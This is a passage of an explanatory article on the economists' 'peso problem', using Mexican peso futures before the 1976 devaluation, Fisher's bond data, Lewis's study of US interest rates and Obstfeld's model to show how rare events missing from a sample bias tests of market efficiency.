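# The Peso Problem and Rare Disasters Missing from the Data

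## The Mexican peso before 1976 and the concepts needed to read it

A peso problem is a misleading inference from a sample in which a rare event that people rationally allowed for occurred less often than its true probability implies. Economists use the term mostly for exchange rates, interest rates and share prices, which respond to expectations long before any event occurs. The name comes from the Mexican currency, and the Mexican figures are simple enough to work through by hand.

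From April 1954 to August 1976, Mexico held the peso at 0.08 US dollars, or 12.5 pesos to the dollar. For twenty-two years, anyone who forecast no change was right. Traders in Chicago nevertheless priced pesos for later delivery below the official rate. A year before delivery, contracts for June 1975 sold at a discount of 2.6 percent, and contracts for June 1976 at 2.7 percent. Both times the peso was still at 0.08 dollars when the contracts came due, so the buyers made money. On 31 August 1976, less than three months after the June 1976 contracts expired, the Mexican government floated the peso, which meant it stopped defending a fixed price and let the exchange rate be set by trading. The peso fell to about 0.05 dollars.

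Before August 1976, the discount on peso futures looked like a persistent pricing error that offered a small riskless profit to anyone willing to trust the Mexican government. Afterwards, it looked more like an insurance premium. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing what a futures price contains.

### Prices for later delivery

The spot rate is the price of a currency for delivery now. A forward rate is a price that two parties agree now for delivery on a later date, with no money changing hands until then. A futures contract is a similar agreement traded in standard sizes on an exchange, which settles gains and losses every day. The economists Hodrick and Srivastava showed that forward rates and futures prices are approximately equal despite the daily settlement, so the examples below treat them as the same.

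Peso futures were actively traded. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange listed the contract in May 1972 and had to withdraw it in November 1985 because of restrictions from Mexico's central bank, according to FX Markets' *Mexican Central Bank Lifts Bar To CME's Planned Peso Futures*. A Mexican thesis, *Eficiencia en futuros y opciones*, lists it among the most active futures contracts in the world in 1973, 1975 and 1976. This matters a little for the argument, because a price from a thinly traded market would be weak evidence of what people expected.

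The forward discount is how far the forward rate is below the spot rate. At a discount of 2.65 percent, midway between the two Chicago figures, the price for delivery in a year is $0.08 × 0.9735, or about $0.0779 per peso. A trader who agrees to buy a million pesos at that price will pay $77,880. If the peg holds, the pesos are worth $80,000 on delivery and the trader gains $2,120. If the peso has dropped to $0.05, they are worth $50,000 and the trader loses $27,880.

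The same discount shows up in interest rates. Suppose a dollar deposit pays 6 percent, a rate invented for illustration. A saver with $1,000 can deposit it and have $1,060 in a year. Or the saver can buy 12,500 pesos, deposit them in Mexico, and sell the proceeds forward at $0.0779 per peso, which fixes the exchange rate in advance. If the two deposits are equally safe and money can move freely, both routes must pay the same, or everyone would take the better one. The Mexican deposit must therefore pay about 8.9 percent, with the extra interest offsetting the forward discount on the peso. Economists call this covered interest parity, "covered" because the forward sale covers the currency risk.

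Uncovered interest parity leaves out the forward sale. It holds that the gap between the two interest rates equals the change people expect in the exchange rate, so the extra interest on pesos just makes up for the expected loss on the currency. Unlike covered parity, it is a claim about expectations, and no trader can enforce it without taking a risk.

In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a low-interest currency and lends in a high-interest one. Someone who borrows $1,000 at 6 percent and lends it in pesos at 8.9 percent, without selling the pesos forward, earns about $29 in a year when the peg holds and loses about $379 in a year when the peso falls to $0.05.

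### From a discount to a probability

What exchange rate should a sensible person have expected in 1975? Probably not 0.0779 dollars. Either the peg would survive the year, and the peso would be worth 0.08, or it would not, and the peso would be worth a good deal less. The expected rate is an average over the two cases, each weighted by its probability. The economist José Saúl Lizondo (1983), in *Foreign exchange futures prices under fixed exchange rates*, built a model of the Mexican market on an average of this kind. In its simplest form,

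expected rate = (1 − p)S₀ + pS₁

where S₀ is the pegged rate, S₁ is the rate after a devaluation, and p is the probability that the devaluation comes before delivery.

To get from this formula to the futures price one needs an assumption about the traders. The simplest is that they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the expected number of dollars and nothing else. Risk-neutral traders will buy any contract priced below the expected rate and sell any contract priced above it, until the futures price and the expected rate are equal. The discount then equals the probability of a devaluation times its size. The fall from 0.08 to 0.05 is 37.5 percent, so

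0.0265 = p × 0.375, which gives p ≈ 0.07.

If traders gave the peg a 7 percent chance of breaking within the year, the resulting discount would look like a persistent error. It takes about 14 years of discounts, at 2.65 percent each, to offset one fall of 37.5 percent. Those are thirteen years without a devaluation plus the year of the devaluation, since the buyer gets the discount in that year too. Two profitable years in a row are little evidence against a 7 percent risk, because at that risk the probability of two straight years without a devaluation is about 86 percent.

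This calculation uses the actual size of the peso's fall, which traders in 1975 did not know. If they had feared a fall of only 20 percent, the same discount would have implied a yearly probability of devaluation of about 13 percent. A single futures price gives only the product of the fall's probability and size, so it can't determine either one alone.

The size of the fall also needs care because many accounts give it as 46 percent, which is close to the logarithmic change. The natural logarithm of 0.05/0.08 is −0.47, and the difference between 46 and 47 doesn't matter here because 0.05 is a rounded price. Economists use logarithms because the ordinary percentage depends on which currency one starts from. The peso lost 37.5 percent against the dollar, while the dollar rose by 60 percent against the peso, from 12.5 pesos to 20. In logarithms, the change is about 47 percent in either direction.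 Putting 46 percent into the formula as if it were an ordinary fall gives a probability of under 6 percent.

Blanco (1986), in *The Term Structure of the Futures Exchange Rates*, let the probability of devaluation change every quarter in a model fitted to Chicago futures prices from 1973 to 1981, for delivery in three, six and nine months. The model still treats each price as a risk-neutral average, but over more possible paths. A price for delivery in two quarters, for instance, averages over four histories: a devaluation in both quarters, in the nearer one only, in the later one only, or in neither. Unlike Lizondo's model, which assumed the probabilities, this one derives them from an account of how the central bank behaves. The bank defends the peg until its foreign reserves reach a floor and then devalues, so anything that drains the reserves raises the risk of devaluation.

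The model accounted for 90 to 95 percent of the variation in the three futures prices. For the second quarter of 1976, the estimated probability of a devaluation climbed towards one as the horizon lengthened to nine months, and the same happened for the first quarter of 1982, when another devaluation came. This gives some support to the view that the discount reflected a reasoned fear, but the support is limited because Blanco estimated the model on a sample that includes the 1976 devaluation, so nobody could have made this forecast with it at the time. In an earlier version by Blanco and Peter Garber, the probabilities peaked during the devaluations, too late to be of use. The peaks came earlier only with a different treatment of the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for price levels in the two countries). Large errors remained just after each devaluation.

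### Being right on average and wrong every year

In discussions of the peso, "rational" has a narrow meaning. People have rational expectations if their forecasts use the true probabilities, given what they know at the time. Their forecasts can still turn out to be wrong. A forecaster who gave rain a 10 percent chance every day for a month was rational if that was the true chance, even if it never rained.

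A forecast error is the realised value minus the expected value. With p at 7 percent, the expected peso is 0.0779 dollars, which matches neither outcome, so there is an error every year. The error is about +0.0021 dollars in a quiet year and about −0.0279 in the year of the devaluation. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cancel, which is all that rational expectations requires. But a researcher who stops collecting data in July 1976 has only positive errors, with no negative error to offset them. The pattern was known in theory before anyone fitted Mexican data to it. Blanco cites the economist William Krasker for the result that under a fixed exchange rate the errors run in one direction as long as no devaluation occurs, and in the other when it does.

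The Philadelphia Fed (2000), a regional bank of the US central bank, explains that asset prices depend on unlikely outcomes as well as the most likely one, and that a properly working market can look flawed when an unlikely outcome differs enough from present conditions.

Options show the unlikely outcome more directly than futures do. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a set price. Suppose a one-year option gives its holder the right to sell a million pesos at 0.075 dollars each. If the peg holds, the option expires worthless, because pesos sell for 0.08 dollars in the market. If the peso falls to 0.05 dollars, the option pays $25,000. A risk-neutral seller who puts the chance of that devaluation at 7 percent would charge about $1,750, leaving interest aside. Like a fire insurer in a year without fires, the seller keeps the whole premium in any year without a devaluation.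 Several such years in a row make selling these options look very profitable.

### When the loss hurts more than the gain pleases

Traders are seldom risk-neutral. Most people want more than a fair price for taking on a possible loss that would come when they can least afford it. The extra expected return they require for bearing a risk is called the risk premium. Part of the discount on the peso may have been such a premium, in which case the true probability of devaluation was lower than 7 percent.

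How much lower depends on how strongly people dislike risk and how badly off they are when the peso falls. Economists measure the dislike of risk with relative risk aversion, written γ, which describes a person's attitude to gambles over a given proportion of their consumption. If someone with γ = 1 faced an even chance of consuming 10 percent more or 10 percent less next year, they would give up about half a percent of consumption to avoid the gamble, while someone with γ = 4 would give up about 2 percent. In the standard formula, the value of one more dollar to a person who consumes C is proportional to C to the power −γ. A 10 percent drop in consumption therefore makes a dollar worth 1.11 times as much to the person with γ = 1 and 1.52 times as much to the person with γ = 4.

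These weights are the basis of the stochastic discount factor, which is the weight investors place today on a dollar received in a given future state. The weight is high in states where money is scarce, and "stochastic" means only that it differs from one state to another. An asset's price today is the sum, over all future states, of its payoff times the weight times the state's probability. If M is the weight, the forward rate is the expected value of the product of M and the future spot rate, divided by the expected value of M.

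Suppose the people who buy peso futures have γ = 4 and see their consumption drop by 10 percent when Mexico devalues, perhaps because their other business is there. A dollar in the devaluation state then counts 1.52 times as much as a dollar in the quiet state. In the futures price, the weight on devaluation is no longer p but

1.52p / (1 − p + 1.52p).

If we set this equal to the 7 percent that the discount implies, the true p is about 4.8 percent, or one devaluation every 21 years instead of every 14. Of the 2.65 percent discount, 1.78 points compensate for the peso's expected fall and 0.87 points are a risk premium. The imaginary option still costs $1,770, but the seller now expects to pay out only about $1,190 a year and keep the difference as a reward for carrying the risk.

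None of those inputs comes from Mexican data, and other values would work equally well. For a New York trader whose finances don't depend on Mexico, M is the same in both states, so the premium vanishes and the answer returns to 7 percent. An exporter who earns dollars and pays wages in pesos benefits from a devaluation, so the premium changes sign. We can't tell from the discount alone which of these people set the price.

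Researchers face the same problem when they test whether forward rates predict spot rates. Frankel and Meese (1987), in *Are Exchange Rates Excessively Variable?*, describe this as a joint test of rational expectations and risk neutrality. If the forward rate misses in the same direction year after year, traders may be forecasting badly, or they may be forecasting well and demanding a risk premium. The peso adds a third possibility, that they are forecasting well, demanding no premium, and allowing for an event that has not happened yet.

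### Where the name and the idea come from

Nobody is sure who coined the term "peso problem", but it is usually attributed to Milton Friedman. In the 1970s he noticed that Mexican bank deposits paid far more interest than comparable American ones, even though the exchange rate had not moved in about twenty years, and he attributed the gap to fear of a devaluation.

The statistical point has a clearer origin. Obstfeld (1987), in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, credits Kenneth Rogoff with being the first to notice how the fear of devaluation affects tests of market efficiency, which check whether prices make full use of the available information. Lewis (1991), who looked for the same effect in American interest rates, also credits him. In 1977, while a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rogoff wrote an unpublished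 manuscript on rational expectations in the foreign exchange market. He wrote his thesis, *Essays on expectations and exchange rate volatility* (Rogoff, 1980), under the economist Rudiger Dornbusch.

One essay in it tests whether currency futures prices follow a martingale, a series whose best forecast for tomorrow is today's value. The peso was an awkward case because, if the peg held, a contract that started at 0.0779 dollars had to climb to 0.08 by the delivery date. In any year without a devaluation, the price therefore drifted upwards, and the test would count that drift as predictable profit.

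Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson analyzed a similar problem in a 1978 article on the price of gold when governments hold large stocks and may sell them at any time. Obstfeld calls the article the first theoretical analysis of a peso-type problem, although it is not about Mexico. The threat of an official sale affects the gold price as the threat of a devaluation affected peso futures.

The term appeared in the title of a journal article in April 1980, Krasker's *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*. Krasker (1980) argued that the standard tests are not always valid when there is a small probability of an event that would change an exchange rate greatly. He studied the forward market between the German mark and the British pound during the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s, which earlier researchers had concluded was inefficient. Krasker showed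 that one can sometimes construct a different test where the usual ones fail, applied it to the same period, and reversed their conclusion. Unlike the Mexican case, this one shows that the rare event in a peso problem need not be a disaster, since the possible event was a currency reform that would end the inflation, as one did in late 1923.

Lothian, Pownall and Koedijk (2013) argue in *I discovered the peso problem* that the American economist Irving Fisher discovered the problem much earlier. They credit him as the first both to state uncovered interest parity and to explain some of its failures in this way. The evidence comes from bond prices that Fisher collected in the 1890s, and Campbell, Koedijk and colleagues (2007) examine it in detail in *Irving Fisher and the UIP Puzzle*.

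Fisher compared US bonds payable in gold with US bonds payable in paper dollars. The paper bonds yielded 0.3 percentage points more in 1893 and 1.1 points more by 1896. During this period, a political movement was pressing for the free coinage of silver, which would have caused inflation and weakened the dollar. The Democratic Party added the demand to its platform in July 1896. Fisher attributed the widening gap to that prospect. The Democrats lost the election and the dollar kept its gold value, so holders of paper bonds had earned extra interest for the risk of a fall in the dollar that did not happen.

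In the other case, investors in London could buy Indian government bonds payable in sterling or in silver rupees. The rupee had been losing value since the mid-1870s, and by 1890 the gap between the two yields had widened from about 0.2 percentage points to more than one. The rupee reached its new legal rate of 16 pence in 1898 and stayed there, but the yield gap lasted another two or three years because, in Fisher's words, "the public refused to have confidence" until the rate had proved itself.

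Whether Fisher discovered the peso problem is a matter of interpretation. He saw clearly that interest rates can reflect the possibility of a change that does not happen. But he also thought that people generally adjusted late and inaccurately to changes in the value of money, so the slow return of confidence in the rupee could have been either reasonable doubt or a slow reaction. The modern idea requires the doubt to be reasonable. Rogoff added that even if every trader forecasts as well as possible, a researcher with a sample in which the feared change does not occur will find evidence of error in the forecasts.

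## What a peso problem is and how it biases a sample

Rogoff argued that traders allow for a change that does not appear in the researcher's data. Some economists who adopted the term have dropped the requirement that the change be missing from the data, so papers on "the peso problem" can be about rather different things.

### A narrow sense and a broad one

Obstfeld defined a peso problem as arising when market forecasts reflect the possibility of major events that are relatively infrequent in the researcher's data. He saw it as a problem of inference from small samples. In one of his examples, the US Treasury Secretary announces that the dollar is too strong, and traders may sensibly expect a policy that pushes it down. If the policy is slow to come, they will underestimate the dollar month after month, until they conclude that the announcement was only talk. To judge whether these traders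 were foolish, a researcher needs data on many such announcements, including some that the government acted on, rather than a longer series of exchange rates after the same announcement.

*Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure* (Lewis, 1991) gives a similar definition but ties it to an abrupt policy change that the market expects but that does not come for some time. *Exchange Rates and Interest Parity* (Engel, 2013) describes the peso problem as the possibility that empirical work mismeasures the exchange rate people expect. The two descriptions are compatible because researchers can't observe expectations directly and usually substitute the average of what happened, which is a poor measure of expectations when one of the possible outcomes is missing.

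Other definitions leave out the sample. *Peso Problems* (Evans, 1995), a survey of the effects on asset prices in general, defines a peso problem as a situation in which possible discrete shifts in the distribution of future shocks affect people's rational expectations. A discrete shift is a jump from one set of probabilities to another rather than a gradual drift. By this definition, Mexico had a peso problem in 1975 whether or not anyone was collecting data. The economist John Cochrane's 2001 definition is looser still. He treats "peso problem" as a generic term for "the effects of small probabilities of large events on empirical work". Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2008) adopt his definition in their work on the carry trade.

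The broad sense takes in real effects on prices as well as errors of inference. Evans's survey covers the relation between realised and expected returns, the relation between asset prices and fundamentals (the dividends or other payments behind a price), and the determination of risk premia. The link with fundamentals is easy to illustrate. Take a share that pays $5 a year, owned by risk-neutral investors who discount the future at 5 percent. If the company has a probability p each year of failing before it pays, after which it pays nothing more, the share is worth

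5(1 − p) / (0.05 + p).

With no risk of failure, the share price is $100. At a risk of 1 percent a year it is $82.50, and at 2 percent it is $70. A rise in the risk from 1 to 2 percent therefore lowers the price by 15 percent, even though every dividend is still paid in full. Someone comparing the share price with the dividends would see a large fall in the price for no visible reason.

Whether a risk premium counts as a peso problem can depend on which of the two senses is used. Farhi and Gabaix build a model of exchange rates on the idea that risk premia depend heavily on the possibility of rare, extreme events. If the idea is right, an investor who holds the riskier currency should earn more on average, even over a period in which disasters occur as often as expected, because the extra return is compensation for bearing the risk. No event is missing from such a sample, so the extra return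 is not a peso problem in the narrow sense, though it could be one under Cochrane's wording.

The narrow sense is more useful for judging evidence because it leads to a prediction. If a missing event fully explains the anomaly, the anomaly should shrink as the data come to include the event about as often as its probability implies. Lewis writes that the bias in interest rates would disappear with enough observations that include the second policy. Some economists require the event to be absent altogether. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM*, which is about estimating people's attitudes to risk from asset prices, concerns a catastrophe that "just happens not to occur in the sample". Complete absence keeps the algebra simple, but a sample with one devaluation would also mislead a researcher if the odds implied three.

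### A forecast that averages over two regimes

A regime is a period in which one set of rules or probabilities governs a variable, such as a fixed exchange rate. Suppose regime A is in force and regime B may replace it. People expect the value a if A lasts and the value b if B takes over, and they give the switch a probability p. Their forecast is the same kind of average as for the peso:

forecast = (1 − p)a + pb.

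While A lasts, the realised value is a plus some ordinary noise u, which averages zero. Subtracting the forecast leaves

error while A lasts = u + p(a − b).

So the forecast error is noise plus the probability of a switch times the gap between the two expected values. If B does arrive, the error is

error when B arrives = u − (1 − p)(a − b).

This error has the opposite sign and is much larger because p is small. When the two errors are weighted by their probabilities, they cancel apart from the noise, as they did for the peso, but only in data that include B.

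Lewis worked out a decomposition of this kind for US interest rates. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, switched from targeting interest rates to targeting a measure of bank reserves, which let interest rates swing widely. The rate on one-month Eurodollar deposits (dollar deposits in banks outside the United States) averaged 7.6 percent in the mid-1970s and 15.3 percent under the new policy. High rates during a recession were unpopular, and many people in the market doubted that the Fed could keep the policy up. The Fed did eventually abandon it, in late 1982, but until then any allowance for a return to the old policy produced forecast errors in the same direction.

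We can estimate this roughly by treating the two averages as the rates traders expected under each policy. Suppose the one-month rate is 15.3 percent today and traders see a 10 percent chance each month, a figure invented for illustration, that the Fed will return to its old policy. Their forecast for next month is 14.5 percent, which will be 0.77 points too low on average for as long as the new policy lasts. For the month after that, the chance that the Fed will have gone back is 19 percent, and the forecast is 1.46 points too low. Ignoring any risk premium, a three-month deposit should pay the average of today's one-month rate and the two forecasts. Until the policy changes, someone who buys a three-month deposit will earn about 0.74 points less than someone who rolls over one-month deposits.

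The actual data are broadly consistent with this. From mid-1974 to September 1979, three-month deposits paid 0.22 points more than one-month deposits on average. Under the new policy they paid less, and the return from holding them instead of rolling over the shorter ones also fell. Lewis used weekly data to estimate the probabilities of a switch, found them plausible, and could not reject the model. This is moderate support, since other models could also pass a test on three years of data. The case also shows that the event need not be a disaster, or even bad news, since traders were allowing for a fall in interest rates.

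Errors like these look irrational in two ways. Rational forecast errors should average zero, but these average p(a − b) in regime A. Rational errors should also be impossible to predict from earlier errors. If p(a − b) never changes, successive errors share a sign too often, but only noise remains once the researcher subtracts their average. Serial correlation, in which one error helps to predict the next, remains after that subtraction only if the threat grows and fades slowly.

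The threat of a rare event often persists from month to month, which makes successive forecast errors correlated in a sample where the event never happens. Each error in such a sample is noise plus p(a − b), where p is the probability that traders give the event, a is the expected outcome without it, and b is the expected outcome with it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, while p(a − b) has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next. The correlation between successive errors is then 0.9 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.18. Anything else that rises and falls with the threat will also seem to predict the errors, including the interest rates that traders set with the threat in mind.

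Some serial correlation in forecast errors arises because the forecasts overlap. Lewis's forecasts look a month or more ahead but start every week, so a single surprise can affect four consecutive one-month errors. She allows for this in her tests, and a peso problem could explain only the correlation that remains.

### Fifty years without a disaster

In a peso problem, estimates are wrong on average across the samples in which the rare disaster did not occur, and a researcher has only the one sample that history provided. This is not bias in the usual statistical sense, which means that an estimate's average over all possible samples differs from the true value. Here that average is correct, because it includes the samples with the disaster.

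Suppose an asset earns 4 percent in a normal year and loses 40 percent in a disaster, and each year has a 2 percent chance of a disaster, independent of earlier years. Its true mean return is 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 40, or 3.12 percent. The probability of fifty years without a disaster is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36 percent, and in that case the sample average is about 4 percent. Each disaster lowers the fifty-year average by 44/50, or 0.88 percentage points.

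Suppose also that ordinary ups and downs have a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher would divide the standard deviation of the yearly returns by the square root of 50 to get the standard error, the usual measure of how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean.

| Disasters in fifty years | Probability | Average return in the sample (percent) | Standard error the researcher would typically report (points) |
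|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4.00 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 37% | 3.12 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.24 | 1.30 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.36 or less | 1.55 or more |

At a risk of 2 percent a year, a fifty-year sample contains one disaster on average, and samples with exactly one give the correct mean return. Samples with no disaster overstate the mean by 0.88 percentage points. Since the errors average to zero across all samples, those with at least one disaster must understate it on average, and their mean return is 2.62 percent. Someone who studied fifty years with two or more disasters would underestimate the asset's return.

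The missing disasters bias the standard error as well as the mean. With disasters counted at their true frequency, a year's return has a standard deviation of about 6.9 points, and the true standard error is about 0.97 points. The quiet sample gives 0.42, less than half of that. Our researcher reports a mean of 4 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.17 to 4.83, and the true mean is just outside it. In disaster-free samples of this length, a test that should reject the true mean 5 percent of the time rejects it slightly more than half the time.

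Another fifty years without a disaster would lower the standard error to 0.30 points, but the average would still be 0.88 points too high, so the researcher would be more confident in an equally wrong estimate. A full century without a disaster is less likely than fifty years without one, with a probability of about 13 percent. Daily data would not help either. They would measure ordinary fluctuations very precisely but would still cover only fifty years in which a disaster could have happened. Cochrane makes a related complaint in his teaching notes on foreign exchange, *FX*. He suggests that if the profit on a carry trade comes mostly from holding one currency for the whole sample, there may be only one data point.

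The asset also looks much safer than it is. Investors often rank assets by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation. If the safe rate is 1 percent, the ratio is 1 in the quiet sample, but the true ratio is about 0.31. According to *FX*, strategies with small steady gains and occasional big crashes are everywhere in hedge funds, and statistical measures are very bad at revealing such strategies. Currencies that governments manage gently show the same pattern, and even long samples may miss the rare large losses.

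In this example the investors know that the risk is 2 percent, and only the researcher is misled. Forecasters who have to learn the odds from past data can make the same mistake. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) attributes the failure to forecast the inflation of 2021 to this problem. If a forecaster fits a model to a long sample with only a few observations from the rare regime, normal times dominate the estimates, and a forecast made once the rare regime has begun comes out too low, even if the equations have the right form. In December 2020 even the latest observations came from the normal regime, so putting more weight on recent data would not have solved the problem.

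The remedies in *Who Saw It Coming?* put more weight on the rare regime. One is to re-estimate the model using only past periods from that regime. Another is to adjust the new forecast by the model's error in an earlier episode. Both remedies require data from an earlier episode. The 2021 failure is nearly the reverse of a peso problem. These forecasters gave almost no weight to a rare regime that then arrived, whereas traders in peso futures gave some weight to a devaluation that did not happen for years. A sample without disasters can produce either mistake, depending on whether people base their expectations on the sample or on something better. Assuming rational expectations rules out the possibility that they rely on the sample, which is a strong assumption when the event is rare.

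### A money supply that may jump

Tests of exchange-rate forecasts also found that the dollar tended to move in the opposite direction from the one interest rates implied. Under uncovered interest parity, if American interest rates are one percentage point above foreign ones, the dollar should lose one percent a year on average. A regression of the dollar's depreciation on the interest gap should have a slope of 1. For February 1975 to January 1985, Obstfeld reports slopes of −2.2 against the yen, −1.8 against the German mark, −1.5 against the pound and −0.5 against the French franc. These estimates are imprecise, and only those for the yen and the pound are more than two standard errors away from 1. But Engel describes the same pattern, with slopes below 1 and often negative, for many currencies and periods.

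A feared devaluation that fails to arrive explains why a currency falls less than forecast, but it is less clear why the currency would rise. Obstfeld built a small model to show how a peso problem could cause this. All its investors are risk-neutral and have rational expectations, so neither risk premia nor mistakes can explain the results.

Let s be the logarithm of the price of foreign currency, so that a higher s means a weaker home currency. The exchange rate depends on the money supply and on where people expect the rate to go:

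s = (log of the money supply) + λ × (expected change in s).

The number λ measures how much an expected fall in the currency weakens it today. The money supply starts as a random walk, m, so its best forecast is always its present value. Each period, there is also a probability p that the money supply jumps permanently by an amount μ. Until that happens, μ is subject to random shocks but otherwise shrinks each period to a fraction ρ of its previous size. Obstfeld made μ shrink because he thought traders would give less and less weight to a policy change that kept not happening.

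Once the jump has occurred, nothing more is in prospect and s = m + μ. Before the jump, the exchange rate must be m plus some fraction k of the threat. To find k, note that the threat will on average be ρμ next period. The expected rate next period is then m + pρμ + (1 − p)kρμ, where the middle term covers the jump and the last term covers another period without one. Putting this into the equation for s gives

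k = λpρ / (1 + λ − λ(1 − p)ρ).

As an invented example, let λ = 5, p = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and μ = 30 percent, with all percentages in logarithms. Then k is one sixth, and the currency is already 5 percent weaker than the present money supply alone would make it. Without new shocks, the threat shrinks to 24 percent next period. If the jump comes, the currency will be 24 percent weaker than that level, a fall of 19 percent from today. If it does not come, the currency will be only 4 percent weaker, a rise of 1 percent. The expected change is a fall of 0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 1 = 1 percent.

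In a sample without the jump, therefore, traders forecast a fall of 1 percent and the currency rises by 1 percent. Their error is 2 points, always in the same direction while μ stays positive, and proportional to μ, which traders knew beforehand. A researcher who regresses the errors on the forecasts will probably conclude, wrongly, that traders ignored information they had. When the jump comes, the currency falls by 18 points more than the forecast, and a 10 percent chance of that 18-point error exactly offsets a 90 percent chance of a 2-point error in the other direction.

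The same numbers show how rational forecasts can point the wrong way. While the jump holds off, and apart from random shocks,

actual change = −λ(1 − ρ) × expected change.

With the numbers above, the slope is −1, whereas interest parity requires +1. The slope is negative because the currency was weak partly due to the threat, and it recovers a little each time the threat shrinks. If ρ were 1, the threat would not shrink, the currency would stay where it was, and the slope would be zero.

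The slope does not depend on p, so even a very unlikely jump can reverse its sign. This makes the model more plausible than it first appears. If a period is a quarter, a 10 percent chance of a jump each quarter would leave only about a 1.5 percent chance of a ten-year sample without one. With a 2 percent chance each quarter, the probability of a jump-free decade is about 45 percent, and the slope is still −1. But the forecast fall in the currency is then only about 0.23 percent a quarter, which would be hard to detect among ordinary exchange-rate movements. The model also assumes that only the threat of a jump moves the interest gap. In reality interest rates also differ for other reasons, and to the extent that they do, the slope should be closer to 1. The model shows that a peso problem can produce a negative slope, but not that it produced the negative slopes in the data.

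Obstfeld's remaining result is about the size of the errors. Obstfeld and Robert Cumby, among other researchers, had found that the variance of forecast errors in currency markets depends on information available in advance, a property called conditional heteroskedasticity. Obstfeld's model has this property even though all of its random shocks have constant variance. When the threat is 30 percent, the error is either 2 points in one direction or 18 in the other, so the standard deviation is 6 points. When the threat is 15 percent, the error is either 1 point in one direction or 9 in the other, and the standard deviation is 3.

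A researcher whose sample contains no jumps will find part of this pattern. The squared errors are larger when the forecast change is larger, so a regression of the squared errors on the squared forecast change, a method Cumby and Obstfeld had used, is likely to show a significant relationship. The researcher would be right that the variance is predictable but would badly underestimate it, because the squared errors in the sample are 4 and 1, apart from noise, while the true variances are 36 and 9.

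## Telling a peso problem from irrationality, risk premia, learning and bubbles

The dollar rose strongly between 1981 and 1985, while traders kept forecasting in surveys that it would fall. Frankel and Froot's *Using Survey Data to Test Some Standard Propositions Regarding Exchange Rate Expectations* found that this bias was statistically significant.

A peso problem could explain these one-sided forecast errors if traders sensibly feared a collapse that did not come. But traders may instead have forecast badly, or been slow to notice that American policy had changed. When researchers have only forward rates to go on, a risk premium or a bubble can also look like a run of one-sided errors. Obstfeld points out that evidence of irrational trading would strengthen the case for fixed exchange rates and capital controls. A peso problem by itself would not strengthen that case.

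### Asking traders what they expect

A forward discount has two parts, the fall in the currency that traders expect and the risk premium they require. The actual fall also has two parts, the expected fall and a surprise. Under uncovered interest parity, a regression of the actual fall on the discount would have a slope of 1, but the estimates are usually far lower. Surveys record the expected fall directly, so they make it possible to split the shortfall:

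1 − slope = (slope of the premium on the discount) − (slope of the surprise on the discount).

Suppose the slope is −1, which falls short of 1 by 2. If the surveyed forecasts move one for one with the discount, surprises account for the whole shortfall. If the forecasts don't move with the discount at all, the premium and surprises each account for half.

Froot and Frankel's *Forward Discount Bias* (1989) split the bias this way and found that none of it reflected the risk premium in their sample. Investors would have done better to expect a somewhat smaller depreciation each time. Frankel and Froot's updated study, *Exchange Rate Forecasting Techniques, Survey Data, and Implications* (1990), again found that a risk premium did not explain the bias. But the earlier surveys covered only four or five major currencies. *Exchange Rate Expectations and the Risk Premium* (1993) used 17 and found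 that changes in the premium accounted for much of the movement in the forward discount, alongside changes in expected depreciation. The result for the major currencies may therefore not hold for others.

Even where the surveys rule out a risk premium, they don't show that traders were irrational. A peso problem also produces surprises that the forward discount predicts in a sample without the event. Similarly, Froot found systematic errors in surveyed forecasts of short-term interest rates, which Lewis considers consistent with a peso problem.

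Surveys can also hide a peso problem if people report the most likely outcome instead of their average expectation. A trader in 1975 who gave the peso a 7 percent chance of falling to $0.05 might have told a survey that it would stay at $0.08. The futures price would still have been about $0.0779. A researcher who took the survey answer for the trader's average expectation would then have called the whole discount a risk premium.

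More data should help separate bad forecasting from bad luck, because a feared event that hasn't occurred becomes less plausible as the sample grows. *A Third of a Century of Currency Expectations Data* (Chinn and Frankel, 2019) uses surveys that cover 17 currencies over 32 years. If each currency had an independent 2 percent risk of a crash every year, the chance of seeing no crash in such a sample would be less than 1 in 50,000. If the feared event were a single worldwide crisis with the same yearly probability, the chance of not seeing it in 32 years would be about 52 percent. A peso problem can therefore explain a pattern shared by many currencies only if the feared event would hit many of them at once.

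### A premium that has to vary

In the risk premium explanation, a currency sells at a discount because investors consider it risky, even if they don't expect it to fall. Obstfeld derives the premium from the choice of an investor who can hold deposits in either currency or spend the money today. The premium on the home currency is positive if that currency tends to lose value when the investor most needs the money. Formally, the premium depends on the covariance between the exchange rate and the stochastic discount factor.

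To explain the forecast errors, a risk premium has to vary over time, and by enough to show up among genuine surprises. A constant premium could make the errors one-sided, but it could not make them predictable from one month to the next, as they are in the data. A widely tested version of the theory assumes that the logarithms of all the relevant variables follow normal distributions. This implies that the premium and the variance of the forecast errors are constant, and the data contradict both.

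Frankel had concluded that risk aversion could explain only a negligible part of the correlation between successive errors. Obstfeld thought this was premature, and cited estimates by Robert Cumby that gave some support to the risk-aversion theory. He also proposed a stricter requirement that a convincing account of the currency premium should explain bond and share markets as well, because the interest-rate forecasts implied by long-term bonds often get the direction of change wrong too. This is a useful test because an explanation invented for one market can be checked in another.

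A risk premium and a peso problem can also occur together. If the event missing from the sample is one in which investors would most need money, the sample contains the premium but no sign of the risk that justifies it.

### Slow learning about a change that has already happened

Traders in a peso problem worry about a future change, but traders can also make one-sided errors because they are unsure about a past one. Obstfeld credits Karen Lewis with a companion to his own model. In her model, people do not know which monetary policy is now in force.

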